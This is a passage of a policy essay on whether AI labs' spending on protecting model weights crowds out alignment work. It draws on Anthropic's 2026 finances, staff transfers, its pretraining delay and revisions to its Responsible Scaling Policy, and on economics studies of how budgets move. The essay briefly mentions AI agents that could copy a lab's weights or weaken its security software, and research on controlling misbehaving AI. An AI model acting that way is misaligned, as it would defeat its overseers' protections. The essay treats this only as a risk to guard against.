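Distillation, the copying of a model's abilities through its outputs, probably weakens the property motive more. Artzi observes in *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions* that if the claims about distillation are true, developers of freely downloadable models largely rely on work that closed labs paid for. Suppose competitors could get 70 percent of a model's commercial value this way. Theft of the weights would then cost the lab only the other 30 percent, or $3 billion in the example, and the private optimum would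 fall to about $145 million. The lab might sensibly spend some of the difference on detecting customers who are copying its model, which would not protect the weights.

How much business a lab loses to theft also depends on who the thief is. A competitor that openly sold access to a stolen model would take the lab's customers but risk exposure. Banerjee, in *Why Steal Model Weights?*, suggests that a developer could train a model to respond in a particular way to a secret phrase, then try the phrase on any suspicious service. A state that wants the model for hacking or weapons research has no need to sell it and can run it in secret, so the lab may not lose any customers.

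The thefts that worry governments most may therefore be among those that cost the lab least. So a lab protecting its own property can reasonably be expected to pay for keeping out criminals and commercial rivals, but can't be relied on to pay for keeping out intelligence agencies. The lab would still lose its lead if the state passed the model to domestic companies, but its loss from state theft could easily be well below its loss from theft by a competitor, while the harm to everyone else is greater.

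### Would better security speed up the race?

Good security also makes a model more profitable to own, which some people worry will encourage a race. Jordan compares two extremes. If anyone could steal any model, nobody could profit from training one, and only a philanthropist would pay for it. If theft were impossible, the first company or country to build a sufficiently capable AI could dominate the rest, so everyone would have a strong incentive to invest and race. The real world is between these extremes, and Jordan argues that each improvement in security moves it towards the second.

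The same reasoning applies to rival governments. If the loser of a race can steal the winner's model, the winner's lead is short and losing is less frightening. Preventing theft makes winning more valuable and losing more dangerous, which gives both sides a reason to hurry.

If this is right, security could harm alignment without taking any of its money. A lab might increase both budgets and still leave its alignment researchers less time before the next model. The displacement rate wouldn't show this, because it measures only spending.

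The effect may be small, however. Jordan's own puzzle about OpenAI's $40 billion suggests that the risk of theft has done little to discourage investors. If so, reducing the risk wouldn't encourage them much. The leading labs also seem to be building larger models about as fast as they can get the chips and electricity, so a stronger incentive may not speed them up much. A government might respond more, particularly if it is deciding whether to start a national AI project.

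Jordan also sets misuse aside, and accepts that the case for security is much stronger for anyone who worries mainly about misuse. The strictest security measures would also slow a lab's own research, so some of the security spending that makes the prize more valuable would delay when anyone wins it.

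## Do security and alignment work need the same staff, computing power and time?

A lab with plenty of money can still run short of engineers or chips, and then extra work on weight security could slow alignment work even while both budgets grow. Anthropic is the easiest lab to examine because it had to publish its finances when it listed its shares in November 2026, and because it delayed a model that autumn to work on both security and alignment.

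### Anthropic has more cash than chips

Mowshowitz reads the October prospectus as showing that Anthropic had raised $141 billion and spent very little of it. The company also took in $3.9 billion more cash than it spent in the first half of 2026. The share sale then raised another $81 billion (Ortutay, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, 2026). Some of that may have gone to existing shareholders, who could sell in the same offering (Anthropic, *Form S-1 Registration Statement*, 2026).

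Chips are harder to get. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the company went from an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter to a loss of $567 million in the third, on third-quarter revenue of about $17 billion. Anthropic mainly blamed $5 billion of computing power rented on short contracts, which costs much more than the same computing power on multi-year contracts, and $2 billion of non-cash charges for a donation-matching programme. A company that pays extra to get chips sooner is probably shorter of chips than of money.

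At the third quarter's pace, Anthropic takes in about $184 million a day. The 200 extra security specialists assumed earlier for SL3, at $100 million a year, would cost it a little over half a day's revenue. Larger expenses would still matter, because Anthropic's managers have reason to watch costs given its computing bills. A smaller developer without billions in the bank might well have to choose between a security team and an alignment team.

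Anthropic doesn't appear to have published separate totals for weight security, alignment or misuse safeguards. American accounting rules require a total for research and development but no breakdown by purpose, so an experiment to make a model more capable and one to make it more honest can be counted in the same total. Security costs are probably spread over salaries, rent and payments to cloud providers. Outsiders therefore can't work out the displacement rate from Anthropic's accounts, or even tell whether the company spends more on security than on alignment.

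### Which people could do either job

Most weight security specialists and alignment researchers couldn't do each other's work, but some tasks call for the same people.

| Task | Skills | Mainly serves |
|---|---|---|
| Vetting staff and guarding buildings | Counter-intelligence, physical security | Weight security |
| Finding unknown flaws in software and chips | Hacking, hardware engineering | Weight security |
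| Training a model to pursue the intended aims | Machine learning, designing experiments | Alignment |
| Studying a model's internal workings | Machine learning, mathematics | Alignment |
| Building and running large groups of chips | Infrastructure engineering | Both |
| Watching what people and AI agents do on company systems | Software engineering, data analysis | Both |

Security and alignment work overlap most clearly in their need for infrastructure engineers. A security team needs them to rebuild the systems that store and run the weights. Alignment researchers need them to keep large experiments running and to build closed environments for testing a model that might misbehave. An engineer who spends months moving training jobs onto an isolated network can't spend that time building test environments.

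The same monitoring work can serve both security and alignment. An AI agent with access to a lab's systems could copy the weights or weaken the software guarding them, and so could a disloyal employee. A good record of what every account does helps to catch either. In a risk report from early 2026, Anthropic used one heading for security monitoring, automatic checks on staff use of its coding tool, checks on proposed code changes and safety research on its models, and a separate heading for weight security. This suggests that Anthropic regards some of this work as shared, though a report's layout is only weak evidence of how a company divides its staff.

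AI tools may be making it easier to move staff between fields. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that the company's hiring managers increasingly look for autonomy and judgment, and put relatively less weight on expertise in a technical field. If an AI agent can supply much of the specialist knowledge, a good engineer can switch from training models to securing them in weeks instead of years. That would relieve the shortage of security staff, but managers could also more easily take people from alignment when security is urgent. Agents can't replace some kinds of expertise, such as experience with foreign intelligence agencies.

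### One delay or two?

Anthropic has described a training delay twice and given different reasons. Radar Digital's *Anthropic files for IPO and discloses delay in AI training* (2026) reported on 26 October that the company's first filing disclosed a delay of more than a month in pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns general abilities from a huge body of data. Anthropic delayed pretraining to strengthen protection against weight theft, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026).

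On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for laws to slow the development of the most advanced AI. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces the paragraph announcing that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei gave two main reasons, weight security and the quality of the model's alignment, and wrote that no incident had prompted the decision.

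The two accounts probably describe the same delay. Both concern pretraining of a new model and give weight security as a reason, and six weeks fits "more than a month". Anthropic could have decided before 26 October to postpone a start planned for November. But no public statement seems to confirm this, and the October disclosure could refer to an earlier model.

If there was only one delay, Anthropic told investors that the reason was security, and five weeks later told the public that it was security and alignment. The security work may have made the delay necessary, which gave the alignment teams extra time. Weight security would then have helped alignment, as with a negative displacement rate, although the benefit was in weeks rather than dollars. If there were two delays, Anthropic accepted one of them for security alone. In either case, the company did not stop alignment work to pay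 for security.

Some coverage confuses the pretraining delay with other decisions. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026), for example, describes a pause in releasing a model. Anthropic also held back releases, but because the software that detects attempted misuse wasn't good enough for more capable models. Separately, it limited its own employees' use of one model while it tested the model further and improved its monitoring.

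### Where the extra staff came from

Along with the delay in pretraining, Anthropic transferred staff to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards. Dozens of technical staff had already moved, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Delays Pretraining for Next Frontier Model Until January* (2026), mostly from the teams working on pretraining, reinforcement learning (improving a model by rewarding good results) and inference (running finished models). More than 100 others were to follow, including several of the most senior leaders of capability work. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the first group moved indefinitely.

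The second group alone is probably larger than Anthropic's whole security team in early 2024. The teams are also suited to the work. Inference engineers are well placed to secure the systems that hold the weights while customers use a model, because they already know those systems. People who work on reinforcement learning can apply much the same methods to alignment. A lab that wants more security or alignment work can therefore find suitable staff in its capability teams, and has little need to turn alignment researchers into security engineers.

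Security and alignment both seem to have gained staff from capability research, though Anthropic hasn't said how many people went to each. That doesn't show whether the two compete. Suppose 120 people moved, 60 to security and 60 to alignment. The displacement rate, counted in people, depends on what Anthropic would have done with the 60 people who went to security if its security had already been good enough.

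| People moved to alignment if security had needed nobody | Alignment staff lost to security | Displacement rate |
|---|---|---|
| 60, with the other 60 staying on capability work | 0 | 0 |
| 90, with the other 30 staying on capability work | 30 | 0.5 |
| 120 | 60 | 1 |

All three rows fit the public facts equally well. If Amodei first decided how many people the capability teams could spare and then divided them, each engineer who went to security was one fewer for alignment. If the head of each safety team asked for the people it needed, the rate could be near 0. The second case seems a little more likely to me because the company is still moving people months after the first transfers, but this is a guess.

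The dozens-then-hundred pattern at least shows that the number of people available for safety work wasn't fixed.

The capability teams lost time. Amodei wrote that leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so a lab with a three-month lead would lose half of it in six weeks. Anthropic's actual loss is smaller because it continued smaller-scale research, which Amodei expects will make up some of the lost time, but far from all of it.

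### How far to trust Anthropic's account

Nearly everything known about the transfer comes from Anthropic, which has reasons to want to look careful. Fortune (2026) observed in September that OpenAI and Anthropic seemed to be competing to show the most concern for safety without slowing so much that they lost customers. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) presents the delay partly as a demonstration of the laws Amodei wants.

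One commenter on StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic had finished pretraining one set of models and would have spent the next weeks on later stages of training anyway. This is plausible because Anthropic had released new models in September, October and November. Another commenter replied that a fake pause announced so publicly would invite a whistleblower to expose it.

The prospectus is better evidence that a delay happened, because a company that misleads investors in one can be sued. But it had its own slant. Mowshowitz thought the October version played down Anthropic's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety, and read it as ruling out slowing down unilaterally. In August, the company had also said publicly that it wasn't slowing development broadly, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). If the November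 account is accurate, managers changed the division of staff and time considerably within about three months.

### Computing power

Alignment research uses a lot of computing power because researchers train and test many versions of a model. Weight security itself needs less, but if it slowed a site's chips by the 2 percent assumed earlier, an alignment team and a capability team sharing the site would each get 2 percent less done. Managers could make up the alignment team's loss by giving it a slightly larger share of the chips.

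Postponing a training run, by contrast, frees chips. Anthropic could use them for alignment experiments, or to serve customers and so rent less short-term computing power, which is expensive. It hasn't said what it did with them.

Anthropic also plans to try a rule that gives safety work first use of a new model. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, the company won't use it for research into making future models more capable. EconoTimes reports that safety, security and alignment work may continue during that time. This period is shorter than the 60 to 90 days Amodei proposes for legislation, but it benefits both security and alignment.

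### Time and attention

By August 2026, interactive AI agents at Anthropic worked six hours for every hour an employee worked. Wilmers and colleagues found that human attention had become the bottleneck. Even employees in non-technical jobs would need half their working week to read everything their agents produced, so staff were building tools to keep track of it.

Security and alignment both need a lot of senior engineers' attention. Anthropic says it has found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. It is also replacing other companies' software with its own code to make the weights harder to steal (Deutscher, 2026, *Dario Amodei outlines AI policy suggestions, Anthropic's internal safety efforts*). Agents can write much of that code, but someone competent has to review it because a mistake could expose the weights. The same few senior engineers may be the best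 people to judge whether an alignment experiment worked.

Top managers also have to divide their time between security and alignment. Amodei has said the delay could continue "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January". If alignment is ready by then and security isn't, the delay continues, so Anthropic has a strong reason to move people to whichever is behind, possibly from the other. Under a shared deadline, the security and alignment teams may side together against the capability teams in November, then compete with each other for the same engineers in late December.

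### When security rules slow safety research

Anthropic now requires highly restricted computing environments for training and running its most sensitive models. Alignment researchers who study those models presumably have to work within the restrictions. The limit on employees' use of one new model may also have hindered alignment work, since researchers who rely on AI agents work more slowly without the best one.

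Using outside evaluators conflicts more sharply with security. Johnson reports that Anthropic has given "employee-like access" to evaluators from METR and SecureBio, which test models for dangerous abilities, and from the consultancy Accenture. A spy could recruit any new person with access, or a hacker could steal their account. A lab trying to reach SL3 is supposed to give fewer people access to the weights.

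Evaluators can have employee-like access without being able to copy weights, which makes that access easier to reconcile with security. Most employees of a secure lab shouldn't be able to copy weights either. Evaluators can question a model through the kind of restricted interface that RAND recommends, read its test results and interview staff. Those who need to alter a model or examine its internals could work on the lab's premises under supervision, which would take more time for both them and the lab's staff. There seems to be no published measurement of how many hours safety researchers lose to such restrictions, at Anthropic or elsewhere.

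### Evidence from other labs

Deutscher reports that OpenAI's leaders wrote, on the same day as Amodei's essay, that they had taken a similar step with their next flagship model. Anthropic's delay is therefore less likely to have been unique to Anthropic, but we can't tell from this how OpenAI divided its staff.

OpenAI's history suggests that alignment work can go short of resources without security gaining any. In July 2023 the company promised a fifth of the computing power it had obtained by then to a new team working on the alignment of superintelligent AI. Jan Leike, who co-led the team, resigned in May 2024 and wrote publicly that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. In the same posts, he complained that safety had taken a back seat to "shiny products". He didn't blame security, and listed it with alignment among the things that deserved more of OpenAI's effort.

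Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI don't appear to have published comparable accounts of moving staff between capability work, security and alignment. Employees of Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic signed an open letter, with more than 1,100 signatures, asking the American government to help create a way to slow frontier development if necessary. Their request fits the view that safety staff are short of time mainly because the labs are racing, but it isn't evidence of how Google DeepMind and Meta divide their engineers.

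## If a lab spent less on security, where would the money go?

The plan to fund other defences by cutting security depends on what a lab does with the savings. They could go to capability research, profit, alignment and misuse safeguards, or defences outside the company. When Anthropic moved staff in autumn 2026, it added people to both security and alignment.

### Four places a saved dollar could go

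The money would most likely go to capability research, because labs compete mainly on how good their models are and can nearly always use more computing power. Anthropic's purchase and lease obligations for the year from September 2026 average about $194 million a day, so $100 million saved on security would cover roughly half a day of them. Nobody would have to decide to divert the money, because the savings would make the next chip contract slightly easier to afford.

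A lab could also keep the savings as profit, but managers often find a use for spare cash before it reaches shareholders. In *What Do Firms Do with Cash Windfalls?* (1994), Blanchard, Lopez-de-Silanes and Shleifer studied 11 companies that had received large sums from lawsuits. The money didn't improve the companies' business prospects, which was a good reason to give it to shareholders, but managers mostly kept it in the company. The sample is small, but an AI lab racing its competitors probably has even more uses for spare cash than those companies did.

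Alignment and misuse safeguards are more likely to get the savings if the same executive oversees them and security, or if what the lab saves is engineers' time. The savings would be limited, though, because a lab would willingly cut only the security spending that goes beyond what best serves its own interests.

The money would be least likely to go to defences outside the company. Suppose $100 million spent on disease surveillance would prevent $1 billion of expected harm around the world, and a lab would bear a thousandth of that harm. The lab would spend $100 million to save itself $1 million, and its competitors would get the same protection free. Alignment work at least sometimes improves a lab's own products. Most labs also have alignment teams that ask for money every year, while public health agencies take no part in a lab's budget decisions.

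A commitment or a law can change where the savings go. Anthropic's donation-matching programme, which accounted for $2 billion of charges in a single quarter, shows that a lab will give away a lot when it has promised to. But that money goes to charities its employees choose, and the amount doesn't depend on what the company spends on security. Without a similar promise about security savings, or a tax, there is little reason to expect any of those savings to pay for vaccines.

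### What Anthropic used to require of itself

The best-documented case of a lab relaxing a security requirement involves Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary policy on catastrophic risks first published in September 2023. Under the original policy, if a model reached a certain dangerous ability, Anthropic had to meet a corresponding standard of protection before going further. The company called these standards AI Safety Levels, or ASLs, which are separate from RAND's security levels.

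Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) required ASL-3 security for models that could significantly help people with basic scientific training make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. The standard meant strong protection against criminals, terrorists, corporate spies and most employees, but not against a state that specifically targeted the company. Anthropic expected meeting it to take roughly 5 to 10 percent of its employees, including people in related jobs. At a company of 4,000, that would be 200 to 400 people.

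More dangerous models would need ASL-4 security, which was supposed to stop theft by states, but Anthropic never defined it in detail. On paper, a lab without ASL-3 security for a model that needed it would have to use a stopgap, such as storing the weights on an isolated network, or else delete them. It would also have to pause the training of any model at least as capable.

Version 2.2 had itself relaxed ASL-3 by excluding employees with access to the systems that handle the weights, the exception that AI Lab Watch criticised. In the list of changes at the end of its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), Anthropic explains that the weapons risk at that level came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and that it thought they were more likely to get one through a jailbreak (a trick that defeats a model's safeguards) than through theft. This is an argument for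 putting misuse safeguards ahead of weight security, or at least ahead of security against insiders.

### What became a recommendation

Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and moves protection against states to the second list. The abilities in the table match only roughly between the two versions.

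| Dangerous ability | Security required in version 2.2 | Anthropic's own plan in version 3.0 | Recommendation for the industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helping people with basic training make known weapons | ASL-3 | Keep ASL-3 protections | Precautions against opportunistic theft |
| Helping expert teams develop far worse weapons | ASL-4 expected | ASL-3 protections, covering more kinds of misuse | Roughly SL4 |
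| Dramatically speeding up AI research | At least ASL-4 | Ambitious security research, full records of critical development work | Roughly SL4 |

If Anthropic is clearly in the lead, or if all its close competitors can make a strong safety case, it will still delay a model until it can make such a case itself. It has made no such promise for a close race against a less careful competitor.

Anthropic promised only to provide information for outside defences, not to pay for any detection or response. If its models could help experts develop weapons that would do far more damage than past disasters, the company would identify the most worrying routes to such weapons, draft recommendations for detecting and responding to them, and share these with policymakers.

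Anthropic's main reason for the change was that one lab cannot control the total risk. It argued that if a careful developer paused while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic (2026) added that it had met ASL-3 at a reasonable cost but might be unable to meet higher levels alone, and it quoted RAND's judgement that SL5 is "currently not possible". That judgement supports the change less than it seems to, because the industry recommendation is for SL4, and RAND was more optimistic about that level.

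Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite at Anthropic, made a stronger version of the argument. The company's leaders thought it reasonably likely that models would reach the higher thresholds within about two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to protect the weights from state programmes by then, except by pausing development, perhaps for years, or restricting the models so heavily that the effect would be similar. The old rules also gave staff a reason to conclude that a model was less dangerous than it was, since admitting the danger could stop the company's work. Karnofsky had felt that pressure, but didn't think anyone had made an unreasonable judgement.

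Karnofsky also described something close to displacement, in which meeting a rigid rule takes up the time of safety-minded employees, who may have more important things to do. Pressure to reach ASL-3 led Anthropic to concentrate on protecting weights, especially by limiting how fast data could leave its systems. Karnofsky thought the limits were a pretty good bet, but worried that the company had neglected many small, unglamorous improvements that would protect it against a wider range of attacks. In this account, weight security competes most clearly with other security work, and much less clearly with alignment.

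### The critics' reply

Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* said the rewrite dropped a pledge to pause. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz argues that it left almost no meaningful commitments about releasing models. Anthropic promises to make a strong argument for safety in some circumstances, but it also decides whether the argument is strong. The new risk reports, which the company publishes every three to six months, don't have to come before a release and can't block one. Mowshowitz accepts that a company might reasonably want some flexibility, but he thinks this much requires outsiders to trust Anthropic completely, just after it has taken back promises many people relied on.

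Williams and Freund, writing for the research organisation GovAI, are less critical in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. They were unhappy with the rewrite at first but warmed to it. They worry that dropping the pause makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, and that other labs will treat the change as permission to weaken their own rules. But they point out that Anthropic kept every protection already in place. The old pause was also conditional, because a footnote let the company lower its standards if competitors didn't meet similar ones. They prefer an honest policy to one the company was going to break.

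The critics seem right that version 3.0 binds Anthropic less, and Karnofsky seems right that the company was unlikely to pause for years by itself. But neither point shows whether relaxing the rule helped other safety work. If the old rule would have forced a pause, removing it mostly benefits capability research and revenue, which the pause would have stopped. If Anthropic would have ignored the old rule, removing it saved little except the staff time spent trying to comply.

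### Did the change free anything for alignment?

No published evidence shows that Anthropic moved money from security to other safety work when it dropped its ASL-4 security requirement. The requirement covered security the company hadn't built yet, so there was no existing ASL-4 budget to reallocate. Anthropic did start publishing a Frontier Safety Roadmap, which lists goals for security, misuse safeguards, alignment and policy. The roadmap's record of changes gives some idea of where effort went during 2026.

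In May, Anthropic (2026) postponed the first phase of its most ambitious security projects from 15 May to 30 September. One of these tested what research would be like on isolated networks, a kind of measure needed to stop state attackers. The company moved the resources to a long list of general security improvements, which it thought would do more for safety. It had also become sceptical that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years. The resources taken from the highest levels of weight security therefore went to other security work, as Karnofsky's complaint would suggest.

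By October Anthropic had built a prototype of the isolated research environment to measure how much it would reduce productivity. It did not concentrate on the physical security to match, "in favor of other work", which it didn't specify. Some of that work could have been alignment. But in the same update the company added security goals for its data centres and for the platforms its models run on, so it hadn't set physical security aside for long.

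Alignment had no full goal of its own on the October list. Anthropic retired its existing alignment goal, on keeping its models in line with the published constitution for their behavior, while it considered which goals would be most useful. It also stopped routinely running one check on its training data because it had found nothing that other reviews missed. Security and misuse safeguards had one goal each, policy had two, and a fifth goal, on monitoring the company's own AI development, served both security and alignment.

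A list of goals is a poor measure of spending, since alignment research can grow without a deadline, and Anthropic moved staff into both alignment and security that autumn. Still, nothing here shows alignment gaining from a relaxed security rule. If anything, the record suggests that when a lab gives up on one kind of security, its security team keeps the people and gives them other work.

The later versions of the policy don't change this. Anthropic revised it four times between April and July 2026, mostly to redefine the dangerous abilities and adjust how outsiders and employees review its risk reports. In version 3.4, SL4 is still only a recommendation for the industry, and the policy doesn't reserve any savings for other safety work. The company added that it would strongly consider pausing even when the rules didn't require it. That November, it delayed pretraining, partly for weight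 security, which is some evidence that it meant this.

### A limit on how much inconvenience a lab will accept

Two safety measures can compete even in a lab with billions of dollars, because labs also give up things other than money for safety. Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* describes a developer that will sacrifice only a limited amount of usefulness for safety. Redwood, a research group that works on controlling AI systems that might misbehave, calls this amount the developer's safety budget. Part of the budget is money, but it can also include delays, lost customers and annoyed researchers.

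Suppose a lab will accept up to 12 weeks of delay a year for safety. Its alignment tests take six weeks, and strict isolation of the weights would add eight. The lab can easily pay for both, but together they would take 14 weeks, so it cuts the alignment tests to four weeks. Measured in weeks, the displacement rate is 2 ÷ 8, or 0.25. The first six weeks of security fit within the limit and displaced nothing, but each of the last two took a week from alignment testing.

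In this model a lab can do more for safety either by finding techniques that require less sacrifice or by becoming willing to sacrifice more. Better security engineering therefore helps alignment even when the limit on sacrifice is fixed. If a well-designed interface cut the time needed for isolation from eight weeks to five, the lab could keep all its alignment tests and have a week left over.

Redwood gives two reasons why a developer might have such a limit. The developer may care about safety as much as its critics do but fear that a competitor a year behind will catch up, or it may care less and make concessions to worried employees only up to a certain cost. Karnofsky's thinking is similar, since his stated aim is to get as much risk reduction as possible for each unit of pain to the business.

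For a developer that fears a competitor, weight security can increase the safety budget as well as draw on it. Redwood argues that such a developer will spend more on safety if it can make faster progress, but that the effect is weaker than expected because advances leak to competitors, sometimes through hacking. A lab that prevents theft should keep more of its lead and be able to use more of it for alignment. It might not do so, but Version 3.0 suggests it would, since Anthropic promises the strongest safety case when it has a clear lead.

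The model fails when somebody with different beliefs decides which measures count. Redwood gives several examples:

- Employees with poorly considered opinions may press for measures that do little, and the company will choose whatever satisfies them most cheaply.
- Outside assessors have to make arguments their audience will accept, so the company will work on what the assessors can easily justify.
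- Legislators may require particular measures, which they must choose in advance and be able to check.

If a law requires a lab to build a locked room, the lab pays for the room to comply with the law, not out of a general safety budget. Removing the requirement therefore doesn't create a fund for alignment. Weight security is also easier for outsiders to inspect than alignment. An auditor can count the people with access to the weights, but can't yet measure how well aligned a model is. Outside pressure may therefore favour security even where alignment work would reduce risk more.

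Redwood expects both kinds of situation to occur and thinks the second may be more important. Its model is an argument about incentives and uses no measurements from real labs. Nobody has shown that any lab has a limit like the 12 weeks above, and Anthropic's decision to delay pretraining suggests such a limit can change.

### Oil companies and flypaper

Economists have studied how organisations move money, though not in AI labs. In *Cash Flow and Investment* (1997), Lamont studied oil companies when the price of oil fell by about half in 1986. Many also owned unrelated businesses, such as chemical plants or shops. A fall in the oil price doesn't make a shop a worse investment, so if each business had its own budget, spending on the shops shouldn't have changed.

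Lamont examined 40 such businesses belonging to 26 companies and found that they cut investment significantly more than was typical in their industries. The cuts were largest in businesses that the rest of the company had been subsidising the year before, so some of the spending they cut may have been wasteful.

This suggests that separate budget lines at AI labs give little protection when cash runs short. If a lab's revenue collapsed or its computing bills jumped, it might cut alignment and the costlier parts of weight security together, even though neither had become less useful. Both resemble the subsidised businesses in Lamont's study, because neither brings in enough sales to cover its cost. The study is less informative about a rich lab that decides to buy more guards, because spending a few million dollars on guards is a much smaller shock than seeing the price of your main product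 fall by half.

Other research finds that money tends to stay where someone puts it. Hines and Thaler reviewed this evidence in *The Flypaper Effect* (1995), named for the way money sticks where it hits. In the studies they reviewed, a dollar of grant money raised local government spending by anywhere from about 25 cents to a full dollar, while an extra dollar of residents' own income usually raises it by only 5 to 10 cents. The two are comparable because an unrestricted grant of $1 million also makes a town's residents $1 million richer as a group, and the town could cut taxes to let them keep most of it.

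If labs behave like towns, a security department that no longer needs part of its budget will keep most of that money and spend it on other security work. Anthropic's move from isolated networks to general security fits this pattern well. The displacement rate for cuts would then be low, so trimming security would free little money for alignment. The same tendency to leave budgets in place would also protect alignment, because a lab that needed more money for security would look for it outside the budget it had already given the alignment team.

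The effect varies in strength. Governments often give grants to places that already wanted to spend more, which can make the grants seem to raise spending more than they do. When Knight allowed for this in a 2002 study of federal highway grants, American states appeared to cut their own highway spending by nearly as much as they received. A lab's chief executive can also overrule a department more easily than voters can change a town's budget.

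The oil and flypaper studies can be reconciled because they mostly cover different situations. Lamont studied companies that had just lost a lot of money and had to make cuts. Most of the flypaper studies concern extra money, which can be spent without cutting anything else. Security and alignment budgets may therefore be fairly separate while a lab is growing but compete for the same money when it is in financial trouble. Most of what we know about leading labs comes from years of rapid growth, so we may underestimate the displacement rate in a bad year.

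### Pledges and quotas

A lab could try to protect safety spending by promising a fixed amount. In the best-known attempt, OpenAI pledged in 2023 to give its team for aligning superintelligent AI a fifth of the company's existing computing power over four years. As the company added more computing power, that amount could soon become a small share of the total. If the total grew tenfold, the pledged amount would be only 2 percent of it.

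Even so, Fortune reported in May 2024 that the team had never received anything close to the promised share, and that managers had repeatedly turned down its requests for more chips. Fortune cited about half a dozen people familiar with the team. OpenAI dissolved it the same month, after both team leaders resigned, and moved the remaining members to other research groups. The pledge had no published schedule and no outside auditor, so the people who wanted the chips for products could also decide how fast to honour it.

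Williams and Freund suggest that Anthropic could commit to a minimum level of staff or investment for its roadmap goals. They think this would cost relatively little and make the company more accountable. Anthropic's old estimate of 5 to 10 percent of employees for ASL-3 security came close, but it covered only security and was worded as an expectation rather than a commitment.

Others want a minimum budget for safety as a whole. In *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2024), Bengio, Hinton and colleagues called on large technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. This would be a huge increase for most labs, but the effect on alignment would depend on whether weight security counted towards the third.

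Suppose a lab has a $3 billion research budget, so its quota is $1 billion, and it spends only what the rule requires.

| Rule | Other safety spending if security costs $300 million | If security rises to $400 million | If security falls to $200 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security counts towards the quota | $700 million | $600 million | $800 million |
| Security doesn't count | $1 billion | $1 billion | $1 billion |

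If security spending counts toward the quota, the quota makes security and alignment compete for money, which they might not otherwise have done at this lab. Every extra dollar for guards lets the lab spend a dollar less on alignment and still comply, so the displacement rate is 1. On the assumptions used earlier, hardening a one-gigawatt site to SL5 would cost $1.4 billion, and a lab that could count all of it in one year could meet the whole quota without spending anything on alignment.

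The same rule would make the pessimists' plan work. A lab that cut security by $100 million would have to spend $100 million more on other safety to stay above the quota. If security doesn't count toward the quota, the lab can't take money from alignment to pay for security after a break-in, but savings on security won't go to alignment either. Separate minimums would also keep the two budgets apart, but they would stop the lab from moving money between them when one became more urgent.

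A quota also needs a definition of safety that a lab can't stretch. Training a model to follow instructions makes it both safer and easier to sell, and a lab short of its quota would have an incentive to count all of that work as alignment. An auditor would need to look at individual projects, which labs don't currently publish. Unless the definition included payments to outsiders, a lab could spend its entire third in-house and contribute nothing to disease surveillance.

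## Who should pay for defences that protect everyone, such as biosecurity?

Almost no one who benefits from disease surveillance, including AI labs, has much reason to pay for it. The same is true of much of biosecurity, the protection against dangerous germs and toxins from nature, accidents or attacks. Four groups could plausibly pay: AI companies, governments, philanthropists, and industries such as DNA manufacturing whose products an attacker would need.

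### A good investment that nobody makes

Suppose an early-warning system for new pathogens costs $100 million. It is worth $20 million to each of three AI labs, whose business a pandemic would disrupt, and $1 billion to everyone else combined.

| Who is deciding | Benefit they count | Cost | Do they buy it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One lab | $20 million | $100 million | No |
| All three labs together | $60 million | $100 million | No |
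| Everyone together | $1,060 million | $100 million | Yes |

The system is worth more than ten times its cost, but the labs wouldn't buy it even if they pooled their money. The other beneficiaries won't either. If 200 million households share the $1 billion, each gains $5 and would get the same warnings free if the others paid. A private company can't solve this by selling subscriptions, because news of an outbreak soon reaches people who haven't subscribed.

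In 1954 the American economist Paul Samuelson set out how much of a public good a society should provide. It should add up what the next unit is worth to each person, and provide that unit as long as the total exceeds the cost:

b₁ + b₂ + … + bₙ > c

Here b₁ is the benefit to the first person, n is the number of people and c is the cost. The benefits are added together because one early warning serves everybody at once. For an ordinary good such as a laptop, only the buyer's benefit counts against the price, because nobody else gets to use it.

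The rule also shows when to stop extending the system. Suppose the country can extend it to more towns in stages that cost $100 million each.

| Stage | Added benefit to everyone |
|---|---|
| First | $1,060 million |
| Second | $300 million |
| Third | $120 million |
| Fourth | $50 million |

Under Samuelson's rule, the country should build three stages. If it pays for them with taxes, it should also count the work and investment lost because of the taxes. If raising a dollar costs the economy $1.30 in total, each $100 million stage costs the economy $130 million, and the country should build only two.

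Samuelson's rule doesn't determine who pays. One option, proposed by the Swedish economist Erik Lindahl, is to charge people in proportion to their benefit. Each lab would then pay about $1.9 million for the first stage, and everyone else together would pay about $94 million. Another option is to charge whoever creates the danger. If AI accounted for half the risk, the three labs would owe $50 million, or about $17 million each. That is almost nine times what each would pay under Lindahl's proposal, but still less than the $20 million the system is worth to each of them.

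### AI companies, because they add to the risk

Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* argues that AI companies should pay for the harm they cause. Legal liability could get some defences built without anyone setting a budget. Suppose the three labs expected courts to make them pay for a tenth of the $1 billion in losses that the early-warning system would prevent. The system would then be worth $160 million to them jointly, so they would gain by buying it. But it would be worth only about $53 million to each, so they would have to agree on how to split the bill.

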